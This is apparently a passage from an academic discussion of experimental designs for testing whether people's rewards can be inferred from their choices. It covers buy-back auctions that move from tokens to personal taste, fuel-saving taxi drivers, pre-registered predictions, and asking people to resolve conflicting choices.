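A longer sequence could move gradually from tokens to people's own values. It might start with a card worth $25, then offer a jacket that the experimenter promises to buy back for $25, then lower the promise to $10, and finally withdraw it. While the promise is high, it largely determines what the jacket is worth to the buyer, as a payoff scheme would. As it falls, the buyer's own taste matters more, and the experimenter can see at which step a fitted model starts to go wrong. Some checks remain possible until almost the last step,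 since no buyer should bid below the buy-back price or raise her bid because the promise got smaller. The last step would drop payment altogether and let people choose something to use or to do. Researchers have run the first step and later ones separately, for example in the card and dolphin auctions, but nobody appears to have taken the same people through all of them.

To test reward inference on practised behaviour, researchers could assign people a goal in a task they already know. For example, they could pay taxi drivers to save fuel for a week on familiar roads, fit a model to their driving, and then use that model to infer what the drivers care about in an ordinary week. Piece-rate work already combines familiar tasks with known payments, but researchers who study it usually measure how much people produce rather than test whether their pay could be inferred from how they work.

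In any of these designs, the researchers should publish their predictions before each step, with the fitted β and a margin of error. Otherwise they can explain away a failure afterwards by pointing to some condition that differed. Salz and Vespa's four-step test shows how demanding this can be even when only the payoffs change. The margin should also allow for the variation between designs that Huber and colleagues found, so the researchers need to run each step in more than one form.

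When people aren't paid to pursue a known reward, only they can judge whether the inferred reward is right. A researcher can show a person two of her choices that conflict and ask which she stands by, as Kahneman did with the theatre tickets. Her answer is also behaviour, and may depend on how the researcher asks. If she is dumbfounded, there may be no reward to infer on that question.
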